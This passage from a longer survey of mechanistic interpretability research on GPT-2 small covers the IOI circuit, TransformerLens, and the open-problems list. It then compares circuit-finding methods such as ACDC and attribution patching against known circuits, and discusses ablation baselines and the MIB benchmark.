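Other teaching material also uses GPT-2 or the IOI paper. Nanda's guide for beginners sets the goal of writing your own GPT-2, and in TransformerLens' *Getting Started* he refers people who find the library's code hard to read to a cleaner implementation of the same model. Callum McDougall's widely used exercises include coding GPT-2 from scratch and replicating the IOI paper. For a weekend hackathon in early 2023, Nanda's *Mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide* advised participants to copy as much as possible from the two demos, and suggested looking for the IOI circuit in other models as an easy project to start.

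### The list of open problems

Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mainly for people new to the field and graded the problems by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks, a B problem at least several weeks, and a C problem perhaps the two or three months of an internship. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a plan.

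In the installment on circuits in real language models, he counted perhaps three that researchers understood well and said he wanted at least 20. He advised readers to start with the smallest model that could do a task, and he advised beginners against models too large for a single graphics processor. He answered the complaint that IOI was a hand-picked task in a tiny model. The work had already revealed backup heads, he wrote, and a few well-understood circuits would give researchers something to test faster methods on.

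Jay Bailey then turned the list into a shared table. He explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* that he wanted to sort the problems by difficulty and to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating one another's work. The table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. It has grown to 339 entries, partly because Bailey gave some variants their own rows.

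Only six of the 339 entries mention GPT-2 small. Twenty-one mention IOI, and another seven belong to a group of extensions to the IOI paper.

| Category | Problems | Mention GPT-2 small | Concern IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 3 | 11 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition (how models pack many features into few dimensions) | 45 | 0 | 1 |
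| Training dynamics | 38 | 1 | 6 |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 0 | 8 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 339 | 6 | 28 |

One of the six is "Why is GPT-2 Small's performance ruined if the first MLP layer is ablated?" Nanda guessed that the model uses one table of numbers both to read tokens and to predict them, and needs the first MLP to separate the two uses. Another entry is to reverse engineer head 4.11, "a really sharp previous token head in GPT-2-small", which is part of the IOI circuit. A third is to train a three-layer model without MLPs on the IOI task and see whether it learns the same circuit as GPT-2 Small.

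The group of extensions has eleven problems, three graded A, four B and four C. Alexandre Variengien of the IOI team contributed many of them, and they closely follow the questions the paper left open. One asks for an account of what the later MLPs do, and another for an explanation of what the S-inhibition heads attend to on prompts that lead the model to the wrong answer. Two concern the guess that backup heads come from dropout, which can be tested on GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained without dropout.

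The first problem in the group is whether the same IOI circuit arises in all five replicas of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Nanda thought someone could answer this by copying Redwood's code almost exactly, and graded it A. Nearly four years later, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) takes up the question with GPT-2 small and all five replicas.

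The table gives less evidence that the list itself drew people to GPT-2 small. It has twelve dated sign-ups by eight people or groups, from April 2023 to April 2024. Six concern superposition, and one person made five of those. One is for an IOI extension, on whether backup heads follow a general pattern, and none is for a problem that mentions GPT-2 small. People could work on a problem without signing up, but if the list had an influence, it was probably through the idea that IOI was the result to extend. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the list was fairly out of date, and he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems.

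### How concentrated the work became

Nobody seems to have published a count of which models interpretability papers study. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) doesn't include one, and its summary table classifies papers by the part of the model they examine and the methods they use, not by model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research review with the same title as Bailey's table, reports that the vast majority of the field's work is on three families of models. One is GPT-style text models, a category far too broad to show how much of the work uses GPT-2 small.

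The gallery of research on TransformerLens's front page is a rough sample, but it suggests that researchers used more than one model. None of the eight papers has GPT-2 small in its title, and four study toy models or models trained on a narrow task, such as predicting moves in Othello. The paper on ACDC, the automatic circuit finder, does rely heavily on GPT-2 small. The gallery is a poor guide to later work because the library's maintainers chose the entries and those with dates are all from 2023.

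Later papers still use GPT-2 small, sometimes alongside newer models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it with three newer models and describes it as "extensively studied". *MIB* also warns that GPT-2 small may rely on different mechanisms from the others because it is much smaller and less capable. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction of earlier work on how models weigh facts against false statements in the prompt, uses GPT-2 small and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia because the original study did, and adds Llama 3.1 8B. It loads all three through TransformerLens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) studies IOI on GPT-2 small.

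On this evidence, the concentration on GPT-2 small is strongest in the search for circuits in ordinary pretrained language models. Researchers who study how networks learn or store features have often trained their own smaller models. Newer work tends to use GPT-2 small as a familiar case and add larger models.

### Why GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's open weights and modest size have also attracted people with no connection to Redwood or TransformerLens. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of whether language models can learn languages that humans could not, compares GPT-2 small to the white mice used in biology because researchers can control its training precisely, its architecture resembles that of most large models, and it is too small to compensate for a language's difficulty by memorizing.

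But GPT-2 small was not the only open model small enough to have become the standard. Nanda's rule of thumb was that a free Colab notebook could run GPT-2 XL, which is more than ten times bigger. GPT-Neo and the Stanford replicas are about as small as GPT-2 small, equally open, and available through TransformerLens. The replicas also come with snapshots from different stages of training, which OpenAI never released for GPT-2.

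GPT-2 small had the benefit of earlier work. Other researchers had studied larger GPT-2 models, and activation patching, the method in Nanda's IOI demo, came from a 2022 paper on how GPT-2 XL and a similar model store facts. Redwood was examining GPT-2 small by May 2022, months before the IOI paper. Nanda then built his demo on that paper, so newcomers had a known answer to check their work against. He also believed that GPT-Neo did the IOI task by combining MLPs, which researchers understand less well than attention heads. If he was right, a team that had picked GPT-Neo would have had a much harder time finding a circuit.

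After that, GPT-2 small's popularity became a further reason to use it. The undated *Model Selection Guide*, from a personal website, recommends it to beginners because it is well studied and has many tutorials. The guide also recommends it for work with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable features, because ready-made ones exist. Joseph Bloom released a set in 2024 covering every layer of the model's residual stream. For "serious research", the guide suggests the Pythia models instead.

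TransformerLens's tutorials introduced people to GPT-2 small, but the library also made it very easy to switch models, since most code works on another model once the user changes the name in `from_pretrained`. It is unclear how many people would have chosen GPT-2 small without the library. Redwood's choice and the IOI result seem to have come first, which suggests that the tutorials then spread them to people who might otherwise have had no reason to prefer GPT-2 small to comparable models.

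### The library in 2026

HookedTransformer's single implementation let the same code work with many models, but it became a burden. To add a new architecture, a contributor had to rebuild it inside HookedTransformer, where any departure from the original could introduce a bug, and support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. Jonah Larson (2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, in *TransformerLens 3.0* on April 17. It leaves each model in the form Hugging Face distributes. An adapter matches the model's parts to a common set of components and puts hook points on them.

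The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2. The supported models include Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and some that are not transformers. Larson is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters.

The bridge changes one of the defaults that had given users matching numbers. It loads the original weights without the folding and centering, so old notebooks moved to the new loader will produce different logits and activations. Users can restore the old processing by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`, as described in the guide to migrating to TransformerLens 3. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, HookedTransformer will keep working throughout version 3 and be removed in the next major release, so tutorials that depend on it will eventually need rewriting.

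The version 3 quick start still loads `"gpt2"`, although that short name is now outdated and using it triggers a warning to write `"openai-community/gpt2"` instead.

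## Comparing circuit-finding methods on circuits already known

From 2023, as Nanda had hoped, researchers used the hand-found IOI and greater-than circuits to test faster methods. Designers could have an automatic method search for one of these circuits, then check its result against the published one.

### How the marking works

A circuit-finding method scores every head or connection by how much it seems to matter to a task and keeps those above a cutoff. The published circuit serves as the answer key. The true positive rate is the share of the published circuit that the method keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of heads or connections outside the circuit that it keeps.

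Suppose a model has ten connections, four of which are in the published circuit. A method ranks all ten and places those four first, second, fourth and seventh.

| Connections kept | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Top 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Top 7 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| All 10 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

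Plotting one rate against the other at every cutoff gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) sums up the ranking in one number. It equals the chance that a connection drawn at random from the published circuit ranks above one drawn at random from outside it. Here 20 of the 24 such pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

The hand-found circuits had to be translated before they could serve as answer keys. Wang and colleagues had drawn links between classes of heads, whereas the automatic methods work on connections between individual parts. The ACDC paper, which introduced the first of these methods, joined every member of one class to every member of the next and added the connections to and from the MLPs. This produced a key of 1,041 connections for IOI. The key for greater-than has 262. The published greater-than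 circuit included all the early-layer connections that help determine where the middle heads attend, but these would have made up more than half the key, so the paper kept only the ones from MLPs.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. (Papers give 32,491 or 32,923. The larger count probably includes the links from those three inputs to each of the 144 heads, which would account for the difference of 432.) The known circuits are much smaller, so a low false positive rate can hide many errors. On IOI, a rate of 1% means about 320 wrong connections, nearly a third as many as the known circuit contains.

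### ACDC

ACDC stands for Automatic Circuit Discovery. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* divides circuit research into three stages: choosing a behavior and a way to measure it, deciding how finely to divide the model, and patching until only the important connections remain. ACDC automates the last of these. A researcher supplies prompts that show the behavior, matching "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

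1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all its activations.
2. Start with the complete graph, at the output.
3. Take one connection that enters the current node and replace its signal with the stored corrupted value.
4. Measure how far the reduced graph's predictions now are from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
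5. After trying every connection into this node, move back to the next node, and continue until reaching the input.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. All earlier removals stay in place during each test, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of the team's experiments.

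On IOI, the team ran ACDC on 50 prompts from a single template, with the ABC prompts as the corrupted set. At τ = 0.0575 it took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. These included S-inhibition heads and name movers but no negative name movers. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether they also included previous-token heads. With τ lowered to about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 connections and found the negative name movers, but it also included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the published circuit.

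On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit and covered all five of its component types, but they made up about a quarter of its 262 connections.

The AUC, which covers every threshold, is less favourable to ACDC. The team adapted two older techniques for comparison with ACDC. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off parts of the model, and head importance scoring ranks parts using gradients. The team ran each method once with KL divergence as the metric and once with the task's own metric.

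| Method | IOI, KL divergence | IOI, logit difference | Greater-than, KL divergence | Greater-than, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC came first on both tasks with KL divergence and last on both with the task's own measure. Its well-known 68-connection run used the probability difference, the setting in which its AUC was 0.461. The run could do well despite that AUC because it used one well-chosen threshold, while the AUC covers the whole curve. The team also joined the points on each curve pessimistically, so a method that finds only small, clean circuits gets a small area. But a researcher studying a new behavior has no known circuit to check against and so would not know which threshold or measure to choose.

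The task's own metric is misleading partly because a circuit can score higher than the full model by leaving out the negative heads. Some circuits recovered for IOI had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 small itself.

### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every connection it tests, and its larger IOI runs took several hours. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It relies on the gradient, which states how fast the model's score L changes as one nudges an activation e. If the activation is e_clean on the normal prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, then

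estimated change in L = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the normal prompt. If an activation would move from 2 to 5 and the gradient there is −0.4, the estimate is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. This is exact only if the score changes along a straight line between the two values.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to connections, calling the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the signals feeding into it, so the gradient is the same for each signal and only the difference in activations varies. EAP ranks the connections by the absolute value of their estimates and keeps the top ones.

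The comparison covered IOI, greater-than and a docstring task described below. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks and the best average, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest AUC on the third. On IOI, only six connections outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The signs of the scores also fit the heads' roles, since corrupting a name mover's connections lowered the estimated logit difference and corrupting a negative name mover's raised it. EAP ranks connections by absolute score, so it can keep the negative heads that ACDC tends to discard.

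The result is odd, though, because EAP approximates the kind of measurement that ACDC makes exactly. Syed and colleagues tested the approximation on the docstring task, in which a small four-layer model fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. That model is small enough to measure the true effect of patching every connection. EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects, and on the best-fitting line they were about twice as large as the true effects. EAP's good scores against the known circuits therefore did not depend on accurate estimates. The team recommended running EAP first to remove most of the model and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on this task.

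### Repairing the approximation

Attribution patching fails when the gradient on the normal prompt poorly predicts how the output changes between the two activations. At worst, the gradient is zero, and a small change to a component may do nothing even though fully replacing its activation changes the answer completely. The gradient of KL divergence is always zero on the normal prompt, because KL divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact. EAP therefore cannot use KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC.

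Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients. They blend the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions, take the gradient at each blend and average. If u is the sending component, v the receiver, z′ the corrupted values and z the normal ones, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂z_v at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1 to m.

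Five steps (m = 5) were enough for EAP-IG, which takes a few times more compute than EAP but far less than testing every connection.

Michael Hanna, who had led the greater-than work, and his team evaluated EAP-IG by measuring faithfulness rather than by comparing its results with his own circuit. They fed corrupted signals into every connection outside a proposed circuit and recorded how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale from 0 (the corrupted prompts) to 1 (the intact model). On greater-than, EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 at the small circuit sizes that matter most. On IOI, both stalled around 0.6 when using the logit difference, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The gap between EAP-IG and EAP was largest on a verb agreement task, where EAP's circuits were useless until they contained about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP gave too low a score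 to the connection from the input to the first MLP.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took the approximation one step further. If δ is the change in the activation, then

true change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. EAP keeps only the first part. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the change, and that the curvature at the patched component says almost nothing about it. Their correction adds the middle term at the cost of one extra backward pass. A costlier version splits the change into five smaller steps.

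They measured the error on the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, the error on IOI fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with the single correction and to 3.0% with five steps. On greater-than, it fell from 44.1% to 33.8% and 23.3% respectively. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, a somewhat larger model, the single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only the version with several steps fixed this.

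Such errors can leave an important head out of a circuit. Exact patching ranks head 4.11 seventh in importance for IOI, but attribution patching ranks it 27th, or 12th with the correction. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, though Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous-token head.) The top 20 heads in the corrected ranking include all 20 that exact patching selects, compared with 19 in the uncorrected ranking. These figures measure agreement with exact patching, not with the published circuit, so they don't establish whether exact patching finds the right heads.

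GIM is another repair, but it was built to improve the faithfulness of whole circuits. It did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by Zhang and Wang's measure.

### An agent that picks heads

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to choose among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. In each round the agent picks up to 50 heads, one at a time, setting each head's output to zero. The reward is the fall in the logit difference on the task minus the rise in the model's loss on ordinary English text. The subtraction discourages the agent from picking heads that matter for text in general. Khadka trained the agent on two tasks, induction and IOI, with new prompts every round.

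The agent's choices partly agreed with earlier papers. On IOI, six of its top ten heads belong to the published circuit, compared with about two expected from ten random picks. Three are S-inhibition heads (8.10 in first place, 7.9 in third and 8.6 in fourth), two are induction heads and one is a backup name mover. The top ten included no name movers. Khadka tested every head separately and found that 9.6, one of the three name movers, ranked 138th out of 144 because the backups take over when it fails. On induction, two of the five heads usually named in the literature made the agent's top ten. The agent therefore finds the heads whose loss other heads don't compensate for, which are only some of the heads involved in the task.

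Khadka then gave the agent a docstring task it had never seen. No circuit for this task has been published in GPT-2 small, so Khadka compared the agent's reward with that of the best single head, 2.18. Without being told the type of task, the agent reached 1.47, only slightly above the 1.40 from random picking. When it could sample five candidates for each pick, test them all on the real model and choose the best, it reached 2.10, or 96% of the best head's reward.

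That figure is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because fifty picks with five candidates each allow up to 250 measurements, and testing all 144 heads takes only 144. A run in which Khadka labeled the new task as induction is better evidence. The agent then matched the maximum with no sampling. When the task was labeled as IOI, the agent scored 1.06, which is worse than random. Filling in a missing parameter resembles continuing a repeated pattern, so it makes sense that what the agent learned on induction carried over and what it learned on IOI interfered.

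### Testing the answer keys

Scoring circuit-finding methods against known circuits assumes that those circuits are correct. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran three formal statistical tests on published circuits to check whether they do what an ideal circuit should.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the prompts.
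- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should be superfluous. To judge this, the team added random paths to the circuit and recorded how much difference it made to remove a connection from one of them. A genuine connection should matter more than that.

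They checked the tests on two transformers compiled from short programs, where the true circuit is known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

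Both GPT-2 small circuits failed all of these strict tests, but they did well on gentler ones that Shi and colleagues also tried. Each was more faithful to the model than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so the manual searches had certainly found something. But both circuits also contained surplus connections. Starting with the least important, the team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and about 50% of the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

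Some of these surplus connections may not come from the original researchers. Shi and colleagues tested ACDC's version of the circuits, which joined whole classes of heads to one another and so probably added connections that nobody had checked. Their origin makes no difference to the scoring, because circuit-finding methods are scored against ACDC's version.

### Why a flawed key rewards its own mistakes

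Suppose the published circuit in the ten-connection example wrongly includes the seventh-ranked connection, which does nothing, and omits the third-ranked one, which matters. The method has then ranked the four connections that matter in the top four places and should score 1, but it scores 0.83 against the published circuit. Another method ranks the four published connections first, with the useless one fourth, and the omitted one last. It scores 1 against the published circuit but 0.75 against the correct one.

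The real keys can include parts that aren't needed and omit parts that belong. A method that rightly left out the removable half of the greater-than key could reach a true positive rate of only 50%. Wang and colleagues' completeness test had shown that something was missing from the IOI circuit. When ACDC at a low threshold finds heads 9.2 and 11.11, they count as false positives, and nobody can tell from the score whether ACDC or the key was wrong.

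These errors can also spread. The ACDC team recommended KL divergence to other researchers partly because it did well at recovering known circuits. If designers keep whatever settings raise the AUC, they tune their methods to reproduce what a few people found by hand in 2022 and 2023, including their oversights. The ACDC team acknowledged that its ground truth was not fully reliable, and Syed and colleagues added that the measure is no help on tasks nobody has yet explained.

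Even if the known circuit were exactly right, overlap with it would not show how well a found circuit works, because which connections two circuits share matters more than how many. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming the country of a capital city with the one for naming the category that a thing belongs to (diamonds are gems). The two had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components in either circuit were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, while the capital-city circuit had a faithfulness of 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

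### A shared benchmark

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) mostly does not score methods against known circuits. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions. *MIB* tests each model only on tasks it can do, so GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI, where it answers 92% of the prompts correctly. It scores no higher than 10% on any of the other three tasks.

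A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a fixed counterfactual prompt and computes

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference. An f of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Two scores then summarize f across all sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and zero is best. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may overshoot and reach an f of 2. This raises its CPR and also worsens its CMD, since it no longer behaves like the model. Hanna's team and others had often used a single word, faithfulness, for both goals.

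The one remaining reference circuit is reliable because the benchmark's designers trained a separate model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method's rankings against that circuit by AUC. An EAP-IG variant did best, with 0.81, and random scores got 0.44. Exact activation patching, the slow procedure that the faster methods approximate, got 0.28. The designers suggested that it did poorly because it was run on fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

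Later in 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares these with existing methods. Selected IOI scores for the two smallest models show what testing on a second model adds.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
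|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid of four methods (new) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Scoring whole paths (new) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75 on GPT-2 small and 0.72 on Qwen. All five methods score excellently and almost identically on GPT-2 small. On Qwen, EAP-IG and the hybrid still score well, but scoring whole paths and exact patching lose most of their advantage over random circuits. Testing only on GPT-2 small would have missed this difference.

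A shared benchmark can therefore make teams' results comparable, which was one benefit of sharing a model. Two teams' results on IOI were comparable because both had studied GPT-2 small, often with the same prompts. The benchmark fixes the prompts, the counterfactuals, the circuit sizes and the formula, and it scores submissions on a private test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data, so teams can compare methods even if they work on different models. It also fixes the type of ablation, which gives an advantage to methods that use the same type to find their circuits.

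Researchers still use GPT-2 small for these comparisons. All three teams in the competition submitted IOI circuits for it, and only one submitted any for Gemma. The benchmark's second track tests methods for locating a particular concept in a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. For IOI, its designers ran their own baselines only on the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small.

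## Ablation baselines that later studies reused

Before *MIB* standardized the prompts, the replacement values and the formula, researchers who wanted a baseline for GPT-2 small had to borrow one from an earlier paper, usually the IOI paper. A borrowed baseline is only useful if the new experiment matches the old one in everything except the thing under test, and using the same model does not guarantee that. Even with nothing ablated, GPT-2 small's success rate on IOI ranges from 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* to 99.3% in the IOI paper, because the prompts or the definition of a right answer differ.

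In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices involved in ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, at which token positions, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. The three that looked for circuits in GPT-2 small all tested them by damaging everything outside the circuit on normal prompts, but they differed in other ways.

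| | IOI paper | ACDC paper | Greater-than paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the model | Heads | Heads and MLPs | Heads and MLPs |
| What the test replaces | Whole heads | Single connections | Paths |
| Replacement | Average over ABC prompts | Output on a corrupted prompt | Output on a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions treated separately | Yes | No | No |

### An average that gave the answer away

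In early versions of its experiments, the IOI team replaced each head's output with its average over IOI prompts from the same template, to remove the head's contribution without disrupting the rest of the model. Ablating the induction and duplicate-token heads this way had very little effect, even though these heads were supposed to detect the repeated name.

Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging activations over these prompts removed the name's identity but kept the information that some name had occurred twice. Later heads could still use that information.

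Suppose a duplicate-token head writes three pieces of information at the second "John", and each adds a fixed amount to the final logit difference. With invented numbers, "there is a name here" adds 0.5, "it has occurred before" adds 2.5, and "it is John" adds 0.5.

| Head's output (invented numbers) | There is a name here | It has occurred before | It is John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
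| Intact | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Average over ABC prompts | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the IOI average, the logit difference falls by only 0.5, and the head looks unimportant. With the ABC average, it falls by 3.0, because no name in an ABC prompt occurs twice. With zero ablation, it falls by 3.5, but part of that drop comes from losing a signal unrelated to choosing between the names.

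Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for a similar reason. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They also found the results noisy. The ABC average avoids both problems, but it requires understanding the task well enough to write prompts that remove only the information under test. This is easy for sentences about Mary and John but may be impossible for less tidy behaviors.

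### Averaging or resampling

Even when the average is taken over the right prompts, it may be a value that the head never produces on a real input. In its case for causal scrubbing, Redwood Research argued that when people say a component doesn't matter, they mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. They can't mean that the rest of the model ignores the output, because replacing it with enormous numbers would change the model's behaviour. Redwood thought the most direct test was to replace the output with the component's output on a randomly chosen input. The inserted values keep all their usual properties except any connection to the current prompt.

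Redwood argued that zero and mean ablation test whether a slightly different model would still work. In one of its examples of how this can mislead, a model has learned to use a spare module whenever another module is inactive. Setting the first module to its average makes it look useless, because the spare takes over. Resampling shows that the model does depend on it, because the module now sends a wrong signal instead of none. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small look like a real case of this, since they made up for nearly all of the lost performance when the IOI team mean-ablated the three name movers.

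*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that averaging activations also gives a different result from averaging effects. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and a later head responds only to values above 3. Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, 2, so the later head never responds, whereas under resampling it responds half the time. *The Hydra Effect* therefore recommends averaging the results of many resampled runs.

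The main argument for mean ablation is that a resampled activation carries misleading information of its own. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the rate for guessing. When they resampled instead, neither the fully ablated model nor the circuit was ever right, because the replacement always came from a prompt about a different sport and pushed the model toward that sport. In the comments on the team's online post about this work, a reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. Another participant replied that the two methods take the same compute, and that resampling biases the model toward a particular wrong output. The reader had been thinking of averaging the results over every possible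 corrupted input, which takes more compute, and thought that both methods approximated this.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have mostly zero weights, defends mean ablation against Redwood's objections. It concedes that mean ablation is a strictly weaker test and that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, but argues that this is not so bad. Mean ablation does give much more complete circuits than patching from a similar prompt, probably because similar prompts share a lot of information, which patching leaves intact outside the circuit, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

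### Deleting information or inserting it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate two ways an ablation can hurt a model: deleting information the model needs, and inserting information that misleads it, which they called spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the component matters. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with a constant trained to do the least damage on the task.

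They then ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI and measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. For the median component, zero ablation moved the predictions about nine times as far as the best constant did, resampling five to six times as far, and mean ablation three times as far. They also ranked the components by each method and compared these rankings with the one from replacing each prompt's names with random ones, as in the ABC prompts. The best constant's ranking agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

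The choice also changed how Li and Janson judged the hand-found IOI circuit. When they set the rest of the model to the best constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the hand-found one. With the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less error. Li and Janson counted this in their method's favor because they thought researchers who had studied the circuit so carefully had probably found the important parts. That premise is open to question, since Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect.

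The best constant can also preserve information that the ablation should remove, as the IOI team's early average did. Li and Janson require only that the replacement be the same for every prompt in the task, and every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the constant can still signal a repeated name. In the invented example, the constant that did the least damage would keep the 2.5 that the IOI average kept. The high rank correlation suggests that this did not distort the ranking of components much, but ABC prompts would still be better for testing whether the duplicate-token heads matter.

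### How far the IOI score moves

The IOI circuit scored 87% for faithfulness when Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with their ABC averages at the token positions the circuit specified. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

- Replacing connections instead of heads raised the typical score to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit preferred the right name much more strongly than the full model does.
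- Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically clear for heads but not for connections.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions consistently lowered the score.
- Prompts that mention the giver first ("When John and Mary…, John gave") scored higher than prompts that mention the recipient first.
- Using more ABC prompts to compute the averages raised the score.

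The score jumps when connections are replaced instead of heads because the original test left every link among the circuit's heads intact. The previous-token heads, for example, could still influence the name movers directly, although the circuit has no such link. Replacing connections tests the circuit as drawn, and its logit difference is then far above the intact model's. Variengien's scrubbing experiments, which also restricted the links between heads, gave 50% and 22%. The same circuit in the same model therefore has four scores, ranging from 22% to nearly 150% of the intact logit difference.

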